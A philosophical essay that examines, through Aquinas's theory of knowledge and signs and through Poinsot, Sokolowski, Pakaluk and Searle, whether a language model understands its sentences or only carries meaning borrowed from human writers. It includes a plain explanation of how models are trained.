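# Language models as stores of human meaning or as knowers, in Thomist terms

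## How Aquinas explains knowing and how a language model is trained

Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274) was a Dominican friar and theologian who developed a detailed theory of how people come to know things, based mostly on Aristotle. His followers, the Thomists, still defend it. According to the theory, a written or spoken word means something only because a mind gave it that meaning and a mind can understand it. A language model is a neural network, a computing system whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it first to predict text and then, usually, on other tasks. It produces fluent sentences on almost any subject, and many of them are true. Aquinas's theory distinguishes books from human knowers, and philosophers who accept or dispute the theory disagree about where language models fit.

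An encyclopedia, a teacher and a language model can all give a reader the same correct sentence, "Newborn puppies cannot see." The teacher knows this. Hardly anyone would say the encyclopedia does, since its pages are paper and ink, and what the ink means depends on the people who write and read it. The model is harder to classify. No author wrote its answer in advance, and unlike the page, it can answer further questions about puppies' hearing or about kittens, as the teacher can. But it has never handled a puppy, and people wrote most of the text it was trained on. Deciding which of the three knows the sentence requires some account of what the teacher has that the page lacks.

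### How a child comes to know what a dog is

In *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947), Aquinas describes several steps between meeting a thing and knowing what it is. An eighteen-month-old child meeting the neighbour's dog for the first time can serve as an example.

The first step is sensation. In question 78 of the first part, *Of The Specific Powers Of The Soul*, Aquinas distinguishes two ways in which one thing can change another. A hand that touches something hot becomes hot, but an eye that sees something brown is changed by the colour without becoming brown. He concludes that sensing requires the second kind of change, because if the first were enough, a stone warmed by the sun would feel the heat.

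Aquinas explains knowing in terms of "form". A thing's form makes it the kind of thing it is, so a dog's form is whatever makes its flesh and bone a dog. In a wider sense, the word also covers qualities such as brown. Brown has natural being in the dog's coat and makes the coat brown. When a child sees the dog, the same form has what he calls intentional being in the child's sight, where it is present without making the eye brown. Aquinas borrows Aristotle's comparison to wax, which takes the shape of a signet ring without taking any of its gold.

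A child who meets a dog sees its colour, hears its bark and feels its wet nose. No single sense can compare what it perceives with what another perceives (sight cannot tell white from sweet), so Aquinas posits an inner sense that brings these perceptions together and an imagination that stores them. The child keeps a phantasm, which is an image of that particular dog, with its size and its torn ear, and does not yet apply to dogs in general. Aquinas holds that other animals take in and keep sensible forms just as people do.

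The phantasm is of one dog, but the child will end up with something that applies to every dog, including those the child will never meet. Plato, as Aquinas reports him, held that the forms of things exist on their own, apart from matter, and that the mind shares in them. Aristotle denied this, and Aquinas sides with him. In question 79, *Of The Intellectual Powers*, Aquinas argues that a nature that exists only in individual things, as the nature of a dog does, is only potentially intelligible, so an intellect cannot simply receive it. Only something actual can bring what is potential into act, so the mind must have a power of its own that makes the nature actually intelligible. Aquinas calls this power the agent intellect ("active intellect" in the English edition) and compares it to light. He also argues that each human soul has its own agent intellect, which it has from God, against those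 who held that the agent intellect is a single higher being that serves all minds.

The agent intellect works on the phantasm by abstraction, which Aquinas has to defend against the charge that it falsifies things. Every dog has its own particular matter, so a mind that thinks of dogs without any particular matter seems to get them wrong. Aquinas replies that we can consider an apple's colour without considering the apple, because being coloured does not require being an apple. The mistake would be to assert that the colour exists apart from any coloured thing. In the same way, the child's intellect leaves out *this* flesh and *these* bones but keeps flesh and bones as such, since having them is part of being a dog. Nothing travels from the phantasm into the intellect the way a body moves from one place to another. The agent intellect turns to the phantasm and produces a new likeness that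 represents only what belongs to the kind.

This likeness is the intelligible species. The receptive side of the intellect, which Aristotle compared to a blank tablet, takes it in and keeps it. Aquinas insists that the child understands dogs by means of the species, and can think about the species itself only on later reflection. He gives two reasons. If people understood only the species in their own minds, every science would be about the contents of minds. Every judgment would also be true, since each would correctly report the person's own impression. A healthy man who finds honey sweet and a sick man who finds it bitter would both be right.

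Once it has the species, the intellect forms a definition or a statement, which is the inner word. In *Question Four* of his disputed questions *On Truth* (*De veritate*), Aquinas compares a speaker with a craftsman, who first has a purpose, then thinks out a model, then makes the thing. The speaker first has the inner word, then an imagined sound, then the spoken word, which signifies the inner one. The Jesuit philosopher Bernard Lonergan, in *The Concept of Verbum in the Writings of St. Thomas Aquinas*, stresses that inner and spoken words do not match point for point, since inner words correspond to realities while spoken words vary from people to people with custom. So the inner word is not an English noun said silently. Hochschild, in *Mental Language in Aquinas?*, warns that it would be anachronistic to find in Aquinas the kind of theory of mental language that later medieval thinkers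 developed. Elsewhere in *On Truth*, Aquinas describes the intellect's conception as a medium through which its operation reaches the thing, so the inner word does not keep the child from knowing the dog itself. *Intelligere and Dicere in Aquinas* concludes that someone who has formed no inner word of what a thing is has not yet understood it.

Aquinas expects the child's first inner word to be rough, because the intellect grasps the more general before the less general, "animal" before "man". He repeats Aristotle's remark that small children call all men father before they can tell one man from another. A toddler who calls the cat a dog fits the pattern. Adults' knowledge can be rough too. Aquinas concedes in *Question Four* that the essential differences between things are unknown to us, so we sometimes name things from their effects or incidental features instead. He derives the Latin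 *lapis*, stone, from its habit of bruising the foot. For him, then, knowing what a dog is does not require a finished definition of one.

The next step is judgment, in which the intellect combines or separates concepts, as in "the dog is asleep" or "the cat is not a dog". Aquinas's example is "the man is white", which asserts that the man is something that has whiteness, not that he is whiteness itself. Truth and falsity in the proper sense begin with judgment, because a concept on its own is not yet a claim. The teacher who holds that newborn puppies cannot see has made such a judgment.

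Aquinas argues that people must turn back to phantasms, or mental images, even to think about what they already know. His evidence is that an injury to the organ of imagination can stop a person from thinking about familiar things, and that anyone who tries hard to understand something pictures examples.

### Why knowing is having a form without its matter

These steps rest on the general claim that a knower can know a thing outside itself only if something of that thing is in the knower. The early Greek philosophers accepted this and took it literally. According to Aquinas, Empedocles held that the soul is made of the elements, and so knows earth by the earth in it and fire by the fire in it. Aquinas replies that the fire in a hearth should then know fire too, so containing a thing materially is evidently not the same as knowing it.

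Aquinas thinks Plato made the opposite mistake. Plato saw that what the intellect holds is universal and unchanging, and inferred that the things it knows must be too. Empedocles and Plato both assumed that a form must exist in the knower in the same way it exists in the thing. Aquinas rejects this assumption and holds that a thing receives whatever it receives according to its own way of being. Matter ties a form to one individual, so the form of dog in this flesh makes this dog and no other. When a knower receives the form without that matter, the form can be in the knower and still be the form of something else.

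For Aquinas, knowledge comes in degrees. A plant has none, because it can take in heat only by getting warm. The senses receive a thing's form without its matter, but still with its size, place and other particulars. The intellect receives the form without those particulars too. Aquinas also holds that the intellect, unlike sight, has no bodily organ, which bears directly on whether a machine could have an intellect.

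Scholars still dispute what Aristotle meant by receiving forms "without the matter". According to *Thomas Aquinas and Giles of Rome on the Reception of Forms*, both thirteenth-century commentators took the phrase to distinguish intentional from natural reception, but they disagreed about what "intentional" means. For Aquinas, a thing can receive a form with intentional being and still not be a knower. Air, for example, receives an odour in a way that lets an animal smell it, but the air is only a medium and cannot smell the odour itself.

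### How engineers train a language model

Engineers first cut text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and assign each token a vector, a list of numbers. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes what happens next. The vectors pass through many layers of simple calculating units. At each layer, an operation called attention recalculates every token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens, in proportions that depend on context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the vector for "it" can take up information from "class". The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, determine what the network computes. The weights are useless at first, and training consists of changing them.

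Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate the prediction task with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The network gives each candidate a score *s*. To turn scores into probabilities, one raises *e* to each score and divides by the total:

p(word) = e^s(word) / (sum of e^s over all words)

For "all", that is 3.32 divided by 7.49, or .44.

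| Next word | Score | Probability | Probability after one adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | .44 | .64 |
| the | 0.9 | .33 | .20 |
| your | 0.1 | .15 | .11 |
| that | −0.5 | .08 | .06 |

The text in the training set continues with "all". The prediction error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct word, here −ln(.44), or about 0.8. If the text had continued with "that", the loss would have been about 2.5. Gradient descent reduces this loss by calculating how much a small change in each number would raise or lower the loss, then moving each number a little in the direction that lowers it. The slope of the loss for each score is the word's probability, minus one if the word is correct. Subtracting each slope from its score raises "all" from 1.2 to about 1.76 and lowers the other three, which gives the last column of the table and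 a loss of about 0.45.

Real training changes the scores indirectly, by carrying the error back through the network and adjusting the weights that produce them, in much smaller steps. Because the model uses the same weights for other sentences, a correction on one phrase also changes predictions elsewhere. Developers repeat this for weeks or months over text that often runs to trillions of words, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

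Jurafsky and Martin give examples of what a network could pick up during training. It can better predict the last word of "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by flowers" if its weights link those three names with "flowers", and it can better finish "The square root of 4 is" if they encode some arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the result as layers of features, which are patterns of activity that respond to some property of the input. Features are simple in the early layers and more abstract in later ones. Programmers don't put these features in the network. When engineers say that the network "learns" them, they mean only that the adjustment of weights produced them.

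To generate text, the system repeats the same calculation, each time picking a token according to the probabilities and adding it to the text so far. A separate setting controls how it picks. For example, dividing all the scores by 0.1 before converting them to probabilities raises the probability of "all" from .44 to .95 without changing any weight.

### From text predictor to the systems of late 2026

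Training on prediction alone produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. It may follow one question with another, as if continuing a list. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions and good responses, still using the prediction loss. They then change the measure of success from matching what writers wrote to producing what raters approve. They collect pairs of responses, ask people to mark the better one in each pair, and adjust the weights to make responses like the preferred ones more probable.

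Training on checkable answers, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, changes the model again. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and computer code. The model attempts a problem, a program compares the answer with the known result or runs the code to see whether it works, and training makes successful attempts more probable. The model does not have to reproduce a human solution, because a method no one has written down can earn the same reward as a familiar one. People still choose the problems and decide what counts as passing.

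The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent gain in ability to this later training and to extra computation during use. "Reasoning" systems generate many intermediate steps before giving a final answer, and they improved most in mathematics, coding and science. At the start of 2026, leading systems already matched or exceeded experts on many standard examinations but still failed at some basic tasks, and the models in use at the end of the year are stronger.

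Developers now also train language models on pictures and audio, so a current model can describe a photograph of a puppy. A model now usually runs inside a larger system, called an agent, whose software lets the model search the web, run programs, check the results and carry on with a task under limited supervision. An agent asked the question about puppies could look up a veterinary source or examine a video of a litter before it answers.

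### What would have to be in the model

The training history does not settle which of the three in the opening case knows the sentence. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. They argue that this inference leaves out the later training and mistakes the training objective for a full description of what the system does. The opposite shortcut is to take engineers' talk of learned concepts and representations as proof of understanding. Engineers use those words for patterns of numbers and their effects, and whether such a pattern is a concept in Aquinas's sense is the point in dispute.

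In Aquinas's account, a child keeps the intelligible species of dog while asleep or thinking of something else, but an inner word exists only while the child actually understands. A language model similarly has weights that stay the same from one use to the next. A user's question does not alter them, but sets off a passing pattern of activity that ends in a sentence.

The question is therefore whether anything in the weights serves as an intelligible species, a likeness of what dogs have in common, by which the system understands dogs. A further question is whether anything in the network's operation serves as an inner word. If so, when "Newborn puppies cannot see" appears on the screen, the sentence signifies something that the model itself has conceived and holds to be true. Alternatively, the weights, activity and sentence may all be like the ink in the encyclopedia, which is arranged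 to convey the writers' meaning to readers but understands none of it.

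## How a book or a voice carries meaning in Aquinas

Aquinas never wrote a treatise on signs. He discusses them when he needs them for other problems, in a commentary on Aristotle's logic, in his questions on truth and teaching, and in his theology of baptism and the other sacraments. This was normal for the period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Semiotics* lists commentaries on the *Sentences* of Peter Lombard, the basic theology textbook, among the main places where medieval authors discussed signs. Readers therefore have to assemble Aquinas's theory of borrowed meaning from scattered passages that do not fit together perfectly.

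### Words as human institutions

In the second lesson of *Perihermenias*, his commentary on Aristotle's *On Interpretation*, Aquinas follows Aristotle in holding that written words signify spoken words, spoken words signify conceptions in the mind, and conceptions are likenesses of things. He says a solitary animal could manage with conceptions alone, but people live together, so they need speech to share what they think. They also think about what is far away or still to come, so they need writing to reach people who are distant or not yet born.

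A name can exist in a mind, in a voice or on a page. Vocal sound is natural, and people add signification to it by "human institution", which Aquinas compares to adding the form of a bed to wood. His evidence is that words and letters differ from one people to another, while the groans of the sick are the same everywhere and so signify naturally. A trumpet call also signifies war by institution, since the sound does not resemble war. A conception, however, designates its object by likeness, without any need for human agreement.

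The bed comparison is limited because a carpenter has to cut and join the wood, while a community can give a sound a meaning without altering the sound. The letters g-i-f-t mean "present" in English and "poison" in German. So the comparison shows that people supply the signification, but it does not show that the meaning is in the sound as the shape is in the wood.

Aquinas also argues that words signify conceptions first and things only by means of them. The word "man" signifies human nature without picking out any particular man. Since Aquinas rejects Plato's separate forms, the word must immediately signify a conception. Beuchot, in *La filosofia del lenguaje en Tomas de Aquino*, adds that a word still principally signifies the thing, because concepts exist to represent things. The word "puppy" in an encyclopedia is about puppies, by way of what English speakers conceive when they use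 it.

Some critics objected that people hold different opinions, so their conceptions cannot all be the same. Aquinas replied that error enters when people combine conceptions into judgments. Two people can disagree about whether man is immortal, but anyone who conceives something other than man when hearing "man" has not understood what man is.

### True sentences and healthy urine

In *Question 16. Truth*, from the first part of the *Summa* (English Dominican translation, on the Catholic website New Advent), Aquinas explains how a statement can be true by comparing truth to health. An animal is healthy because it has health in it. People also call medicine healthy because it causes health, and urine healthy because it indicates health, though neither has any health of its own. Medieval physicians inspected urine to find out whether a patient was well. Similarly, a statement in the intellect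 has truth of its own, but people call the same statement true in speech only because it signifies a truth in some intellect.

On this account, "Newborn puppies cannot see" is true in the teacher's mind in the way an animal is healthy. It is true on the encyclopedia's page in the way urine is called healthy, as a sign of the animal's health. Aquinas adds that something in the urine makes it a sign of health, and the page likewise contributes by having particular marks in a particular order. But the comparison fails at one point, because the colour of urine depends on the state of the body whether or not there are any physicians, while ink marks indicate nothing about puppies until people have agreed on a language.

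Aquinas also distinguishes whether a sentence has meaning from whether it is true. "Socrates sits" signifies a true opinion while Socrates is sitting. When he gets up, the opinion becomes false, but the sentence still signifies that he sits. Aquinas says that the sentence keeps one sort of truth, the sort anything has when it is as it should be, because it does what a sentence is for, which is to signify.

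### The power in a speaker's voice

In the third part of the *Summa*, Aquinas argues in discussing baptism that spoken words do more than signify. Theologians disagreed about how water could give grace, which he describes as a share in a likeness of God's own nature. Some held that the water does nothing, and that God gives grace whenever someone performs the rite. They compared the water to a leaden coin that a man presents to receive a hundred pounds by the king's command. He gets the money because the king wills it, and the coin is only a sign of the command. In *Question 62. The sacraments' principal effect, which is grace*, Aquinas accepts this description of the coin but denies that it fits baptism, arguing that a sacrament is an instrument as well as a sign.

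An instrument produces its effect because someone uses it. When a craftsman makes a couch with an axe, the couch resembles the plan in his mind, not the axe. The axe's own action is cutting, and it helps to make the couch only by cutting. Aquinas holds that while the craftsman works, the axe also has an instrumental power. This power is incomplete and passes from the craftsman through the axe into the couch, as motion passes from a thing that pushes to the thing it moves. Aquinas can therefore say that grace is in baptismal water in two ways, as in its sign and as in an instrument, without being a lasting property of the water.

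Aquinas holds that a body can have a spiritual power temporarily, while an agent uses it, though not permanently. He is answering the objection that grace is spiritual and water, as a body, cannot hold a spiritual power. His example is speech. A voice is a bodily thing that people hear, yet it has a certain spiritual power to rouse a hearer's mind, because it proceeds from a concept in the speaker's mind.

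The leaden coin is a useful check on this argument because it has an effect too. The man receives a hundred pounds, yet Aquinas denies that the coin did anything to bring this about. People's response to a sign is therefore not enough to show that the sign has any power, since the response may come entirely from people who recognise what it stands for. Aquinas thinks a voice has a power that the coin lacks because it comes from a mind that is thinking what the words signify.

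### What a teacher's words do for a learner

In Question Eleven of *On Truth*, Aquinas looks at speech from the hearer's side and asks whether one human being can teach another. One objection he lists is that signs reach only the senses, while knowledge belongs to the intellect. Another is that a person who does not know what a stone is cannot know what the word "stone" means.

Aquinas takes a middle course between two older theories. The Persian philosopher Avicenna held that intelligible forms flow into human minds from a separate intelligence, so human teachers do not cause knowledge. Others held that the soul already knows everything and that learning is remembering. Aquinas compares the teacher to a doctor. A sick body has its own power to recover, and a doctor helps it by the same means the body would use, such as warming a patient who is ill from cold. A pupil likewise has a power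 to know, since otherwise nobody could discover anything alone. The teacher sets out his own reasoning in signs, and the pupil's reason uses those signs "as instruments" to reach the conclusion.

The pupil comes to have knowledge similar to the teacher's, but the teacher's own knowledge does not pass to him. Aquinas says that the direct cause of the pupil's knowledge is reason moving from principles to conclusions, not the teacher's signs. If the pupil cannot see how a conclusion follows from principles that are evident to him, the teacher's words give him only opinion or belief.

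Aquinas applies this to books in his reply to the eleventh objection, that nobody can imprint likenesses of things in another person's soul. He answers that the pupil's own agent intellect forms these likenesses directly, while the teacher contributes indirectly by supplying signs. A teacher's words, "heard or seen in writing", are related to the pupil's knowledge in the same way as things outside the soul, because the agent intellect draws intelligible content from both. A reader's mind can work on a printed page about dogs as it can on a dog in the yard. But the words are closer to producing knowledge than the dog is, because they are signs of content that is already intelligible.

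It is not obvious how this fits with question 62, where the speaker is the principal agent and the voice is the instrument, because in *Question Eleven* the learner's reason uses the signs. Colton raises a version of this difficulty in *Aquinas and Poinsot (John of St. Thomas) on Instruments, Signs, and Teaching* (2017). If the pupil is the principal cause and the teacher only the instrument, the pupil should set the teacher in motion as a sculptor moves a chisel, which gets the relation backwards. Following James Albertson, Colton answers that an agent need not set an instrument in motion. A cook's fire burns by itself but is still the cook's instrument, because the cook uses it for a result beyond the nature of fire. If that is right, a spoken sentence can be both the speaker's instrument for directing a hearer's mind and the hearer's instrument for understanding.

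### Five uses of "intention"

Aquinas uses the Latin word *intentio* and its relatives for quite different things, which causes confusion in these discussions. Barker (2012), in *Aquinas on Internal Sensory Intentions*, sorts the meanings into several broad groups and concentrates on the intentions of harm or usefulness that the inner senses perceive. The usual example is a sheep that sees a wolf as dangerous, although danger is not a colour or a shape. Five uses of the word matter for books and voices.

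| Use | Example | Where it is found |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional being of a form | Brown in sight, an odour in air | A sense or a medium |
| Sensory intention | The danger a sheep perceives in a wolf | The inner senses |
| Intelligible intention | What a pupil's intellect draws from a teacher's words | An intellect |
| Passing power of an instrument | The power in a voice to rouse a hearer | A tool, while someone uses it |
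| Purpose | A priest's intention to baptise | A will |

Question 62 describes the passing power without calling it an intention, but Aquinas uses the word for it elsewhere. Arguments go wrong when they confuse one row of the table with another. A voice that rouses a hearer does not understand anything, just as air does not perceive the odour it carries. An object can contain something "intentional" in either of these ways without containing a concept.

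### Poinsot on signs that people notice and signs they do not

John Poinsot, also known as John of St. Thomas, was a seventeenth-century Dominican who developed Aquinas's remarks on signs into a full theory in his *Tractatus de Signis*. He defines a sign as something that represents something other than itself to a power of knowing. An instrumental sign does so only after someone has noticed it. A hunter sees a footprint and then thinks of the deer, and a reader sees the word "deer" and then thinks of the animal. A formal sign, such as a concept, does so without having to be noticed first. A hunter thinks about deer by means of a concept, but attends to the deer and hardly ever to the concept.

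"Instrumental" means something different here than in "instrumental power". A footprint is an instrumental sign even though the deer was not using its foot to communicate anything.

If people had to notice every sign before it could make anything else known, they would need a further sign to notice that one, and so on without end. Written and spoken words therefore depend on a formal sign, which is something in the reader or listener that makes its object known without having to be noticed first. For Poinsot this is the concept, and Beuchot holds that the concept is the only formal sign.

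Thomists disagree about how much of this is already in Aquinas. Beuchot says that Aquinas has the equivalents of both kinds of sign under other names. Some texts are hard to reconcile with this. In the commentary on Aristotle, Aquinas calls words signs but conceptions likenesses. In *Question 60. What is a sacrament?*, in the third part of the *Summa*, he says that the name "sign" belongs primarily to things the senses can perceive. But Beuchot can cite a reply in question nine of *On Truth*, where Aquinas allows a looser use of "sign" for anything in which something else is known. The safest reading is probably that Poinsot extended the word "sign" to cover something Aquinas had described but usually called by another name.

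According to Colton, Poinsot also holds that signs determine what an act of knowing is about but do not bring the act into existence. A portrait of the emperor makes a viewer's thought a thought of the emperor, but the viewer's own mind has to do the thinking. Poinsot recognises that a voice also has an energy that makes people pay attention, but he treats this as an addition to signifying. Colton's example is a teacher's vocal inflections, which can make a pupil attend to the words without being part of what they signify. On this view, a sign can signify without any power passing through it.

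### An unread book

Suppose an author thought every sentence of a book, and many people can read its language, but nobody ever opens it. Aquinas's explanation of why people need writing implies that the book still signifies. Writing is for people who are elsewhere or not yet born, and it could not serve them if the marks meant nothing until they read them. Similarly, urine in a flask indicates health before any physician looks at it. A sign of this kind needs someone who could interpret it, even if nobody ever does.

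Aquinas says that an instrument gets its passing power from being moved by the principal agent. An axe hanging on a wall is still sharp, but no craftsman's plan is passing through it into wood. Likewise, a closed book still has its marks, which correspond to the axe's sharpness, but it has no power to rouse anyone.

In question 62, Aquinas writes that a sacrament receives its power from Christ's blessing and also from the minister who applies it to its use. The blessing happened long ago, so an agent's past act can evidently contribute to an instrument's power now, and an author's work could contribute to a book's power in the same way. But Aquinas also names the present use, which suggests that the past act is not enough by itself. When no one is using an object, it keeps an arrangement that people can use, but it has the power only when they use it.

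### A recorded lecture

If a student plays a teacher's recorded lecture on dogs after the teacher has died, the sentences still signify, since they are the same words in the same language. Written words also outlast the act of writing, and *Question Eleven* treats them as equal to heard ones. Unlike a transcript, a recording also preserves the emphasis and tone that help hold a listener's attention.

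It is harder to decide whether the recorded sound has the power that Aquinas attributes to a voice. He allows an agent to work through a series of instruments, as a person moves a hand and the hand moves a stick, and he says that the same power can be in several instruments at once. In these cases, though, the agent acts the whole time, and the stick stops when the hand does. When the recording plays, an electric current, rather than the teacher, moves the loudspeaker. A strict reader of question 62 could conclude that the living teacher's voice had the power and that the recording only copies its sound.

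Under Colton's more generous account of instruments, the student's use of the sound to understand dogs is enough to make it an instrument, because that use goes beyond the nature of a loudspeaker. But the sound is then the student's instrument, and its power comes from the student's mind. This suits *Question Eleven* well. It gives up the claim in question 62 that the power comes from a concept in the speaker, or at least gives the dead teacher's concept the smaller role of having settled what the words are about.

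### A text in a script nobody can read

Scribes in Bronze Age Greece and Crete kept accounts on clay tablets in a script now called Linear B. Nobody could read it for about three thousand years, until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952. The tablets list such things as sheep and oil. Ventris discovered rather than decided what they meant, so their meaning must have come from the scribes and the conventions they shared.

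It is less clear what Aquinas should say about the tablets in 1900. In question 60 he describes a sign as something by which a person comes to know something else, and in 1900 nobody could learn about the sheep from the tablets. The comparison with the bed suggests that the tablets were still signs, which is a better answer than saying that they stopped being signs and later became signs again. A bed in a sealed tomb is still a bed, because it was made for sleeping on and anyone who broke in could sleep on it. Similarly, the tablets could still lead someone to knowledge, as Ventris proved.

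A script would be a harder case if every clue to its meaning had been lost, since no human being could ever use it again. Only its relation to the minds that once gave it meaning would remain. By the definition in question 60, its marks were once signs, but Aquinas does not say whether that is enough for them to be signs now.

The scribes' intentions would not have been sufficient without a shared convention, judging by what Aquinas says about a priest who garbles the Latin of baptism. A priest who says "in nomine matris" (in the name of the mother) by a slip destroys the sense of the words, even though he meant to say the right thing. But the baptism stands if he says "patrias et filias", with the wrong endings on the words for father and son. Aquinas says that these forms have no appointed meaning, but that people accept them as having one that fits the usual way of speaking. He treats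 the speaker's intention and the sense of the words as separate conditions, and the sense depends on what the community's usage allows. An author therefore chooses which words to use but cannot settle their meaning by intention alone.

### A logarithm that nobody thought of

The common logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number. The common logarithm of 100 is 2, because 10² = 100. Before electronic calculators, people looked up logarithms in printed tables. In the 1850s, a calculating engine built by Georg and Edvard Scheutz computed one such table and made the moulds for printing it.

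A machine can do this because neighbouring logarithms differ by nearly equal steps. The logarithm of 7,918 is about 3.8986155. Adding 0.0000548 gives 3.8986703, which is the logarithm of 7,919 to seven places. The machine has to adjust the step slightly as it goes, which it can also do by addition. It then prints "3.89867" beside "7919". Suppose no human has ever worked out that logarithm and nobody looks at the entry.

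This case is hard to reconcile with question 16, where Aquinas says that a spoken statement is true because it signifies some truth of the intellect. Here, no intellect seems to have that truth. Beuchot's description of a proposition as the sign of a judgment raises the same difficulty, since nobody has made the judgment.

The entry signifies a logarithm before anyone reads it, although a Thomist could say that it means nothing until then. If a worn wheel had printed "3.89876" instead, the entry would have been wrong as soon as it was printed, even if no navigator relied on it until a year later. It could not have been wrong about a logarithm without already signifying one.

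The intellect in question could also be God's. Aquinas says that the truth that two and three make five is eternal in God's mind, and the logarithm of 7,919 would be there too. This gives the entry a truth to match, but it does not explain how the ink came to signify that truth. If the same digits appeared by chance in a pattern of cracks, God would still know the logarithm, but we would not call the cracks a statement about it.

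The designers and users of the table can supply what is missing, because they understand what a logarithm is, what each digit stands for, and what it means to print one number beside another. The designers also understand why the additions give the right results. Their plan for the table determines each entry but does not include them all, just as a craftsman's plan for a couch does not include every stroke of the axe. The entries are contained in the plan the way conclusions are contained in principles before anyone has drawn them. So the entry has borrowed meaning in the full sense, even though no one has had the particular thought it expresses.

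Aquinas's remarks on "Socrates sits" allow for this result. A sentence can signify an opinion whether or not that opinion is true, and it is a small step to say that a sentence can signify an opinion nobody yet holds. That step goes beyond what he wrote, because his speakers always have the inner word before they form the outer one, while in the table the printed statement comes first.

The solution works only if the designers understood a rule that fixes every entry. The engineers who train a language model understand the training procedure, but they have no comparable rule for working out what the model will print about puppies. If its sentences have borrowed meaning as the logarithm does, the understanding behind them must come from other people, most likely the millions who wrote its training text.

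## The case that a language model is a store of human thought

The simplest explanation of why a model's sentences mean something is that people had already put the meaning into its training text. Michael Pakaluk, who teaches at the Catholic University of America, defends this explanation in *La superinteligencia y el Verbo* ("Superintelligence and the Word") (Pakaluk, 2026), an essay he wrote in December for The Catholic Thing, a Catholic website. He reports that all the academics and scientists he knows who work closely with an AI assistant are astonished by its apparent insight and reasoning, which he attributes to human language. In his view, a model is a condensed extract of all the "form" in the internet and in a great many books, including known mathematics and science as far as people have put them into words, and human reasoners first put into language any reasoning it displays.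 *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence* (Pakaluk, 2026), a talk he gave in Rome in June, also starts from the idea that artificial intelligence depends on natural intelligence.

Pakaluk is right to put "form" in quotation marks, because the form of a dog is not in the ink of a page about dogs in the way that brown is in a child's sight. But people's knowledge of dogs affects how they arrange words. They write "puppy" near "litter" and "blind", and they put conclusions after the premises that support them. Training adjusts a model's weights to fit such patterns. In Aristotle's comparison, the model is like wax shaped by human writing rather than by contact with dogs.

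Pakaluk also argues that no single machine does the thinking. One request may go to a machine in Virginia and the next to a machine in Oregon. Both run the same model, but the model is only a scheme of weights, which can do nothing by itself, and each machine merely predicts the next token. This is a good reason not to treat the weights as a thinker, since they resemble the text of a book, which exists in many copies and does nothing on a shelf. It is a weaker reason to deny that anything thinks, because it leaves open whether the machine in Virginia understands the request while it is running. The point about predicting tokens does not settle that question either, since Millière and Buckner's warning about the redescription fallacy applies to it.

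So the case depends mostly on Pakaluk's claim that humans did the reasoning first. The claim is more plausible if it means that people had already written down the *ways* of reasoning a model applies to new cases, because they had not written down every argument a model produces. For example, a model asked whether 48,213,907 is divisible by 3 can add the digits, get 34, and conclude that it is not. Probably nobody had ever written that down, but schoolbooks often explain the method. On this reading the model resembles the Scheutz engine, which printed logarithms nobody had worked out by a method its designers understood.

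### The hotel sign

Robert Sokolowski, a philosopher at the same university, compared computers with writing in "Natural and Artificial Intelligence," an essay in a 1988 special issue of *Daedalus* on artificial intelligence. He thought it naive to compare the computer directly with the brain, because writing comes between them. Writing embodies human thinking but is also an artifact.

Sokolowski's example is a neon sign that flashes the word "Hotel". A traveller who reads it goes in and asks for a room, much as she would if someone had told her the building was a hotel. The person who put up the sign makes the statement and is responsible for it, but does not have to stand beside it. A computer holds meanings in a material that can be rearranged in far more complicated ways than neon tubing. He suggests that this is why the computer seems to reason, while the sign seems only to make a statement.

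He also explains why the meaning survives the rearrangement. An interpreter at a conference on ocean shipping thinks about ships and cargoes, and can sometimes finish a phrase before the speaker does. A beginner translating Greek has to examine the words themselves, checking each ending to find the verb and the subject. People can switch between these two kinds of attention. Someone who codes words as ones and zeros attends to the words, as the beginner does, but never forgets that they are words that express something. So the output still expresses something to the people who read it.

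This fitted the programs of 1988 well, because programmers wrote the rules and chose what each symbol stood for. It fits a trained network less well. Writers had the meanings in mind when they produced the training text, and readers have them in mind when they read the output, but no one has them in mind while gradient descent sets the weights. Defenders of the store view need some other reason to think that meaning is preserved through training.

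The Daedalus essay also compares words with brain activity. A woman looking at a lamp cannot attend to the neural activity by which she sees it. A neurologist can examine that activity but does not see a lamp by means of it, and has to ask her what she sees. With a printed word, the same person can attend either to the mark or to the thing it signifies. The woman's neural activity is like Poinsot's formal sign in one respect, because it presents something to her without her noticing it, but for a Thomist a concept is not a state of the brain. An engineer who studies the activity inside a language model is in the neurologist's position, but on the store view no one is aware of anything by means of that activity.

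Sokolowski did not claim to know whether machines think. He said that "artificial" has two senses: artificial flowers only look like flowers, while artificial light really is light. He thought artificial intelligence would be more like the light if it turned out to transform writing, and would then be a genuine substitute for some kinds of thought. He also proposed three harder tests: whether a machine could state how things look from someone else's viewpoint as distinct from its own, whether it could desire anything, and whether a new distinction could ever "dawn" on it. On the last test, he asked whether the machine was like a household pet, which eats only what people give it.

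Programmers no longer choose the distinctions, since a network's features result from training. But the training text is full of distinctions that people drew. A defender of the store view can therefore say that the model's distinctions all still come from people, even though nobody now selects them one by one.

### A rulebook without an author

In *Syntax, Semantics, Soul* (Catholic World Report, 2026), the scientist Robert Kurland reaches the same conclusion from a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle proposed in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese is alone in a room with rulebooks written in English. Slips of paper with Chinese characters on them come in through a slot. The man looks up the shapes, copies out the characters that the rules prescribe, and passes them back. Chinese speakers outside think the replies come from someone who understands Chinese. Some critics answered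 that the whole system, including the books and the room, understands Chinese. Searle replied that if the man memorised the books, he would be the whole system and still would not understand a word. Kurland thinks that language models don't change the argument, because the billions of numbers they derive from patterns in human text are still only a rulebook.

The replies that leave Searle's room mean something in Chinese. If a Chinese speaker wrote the rulebooks, the meaning came from that person, who understood the questions and decided what would count as a sensible answer. No such author wrote a model's weights. The understanding came from the people who wrote the training text, and none of them was writing rules.

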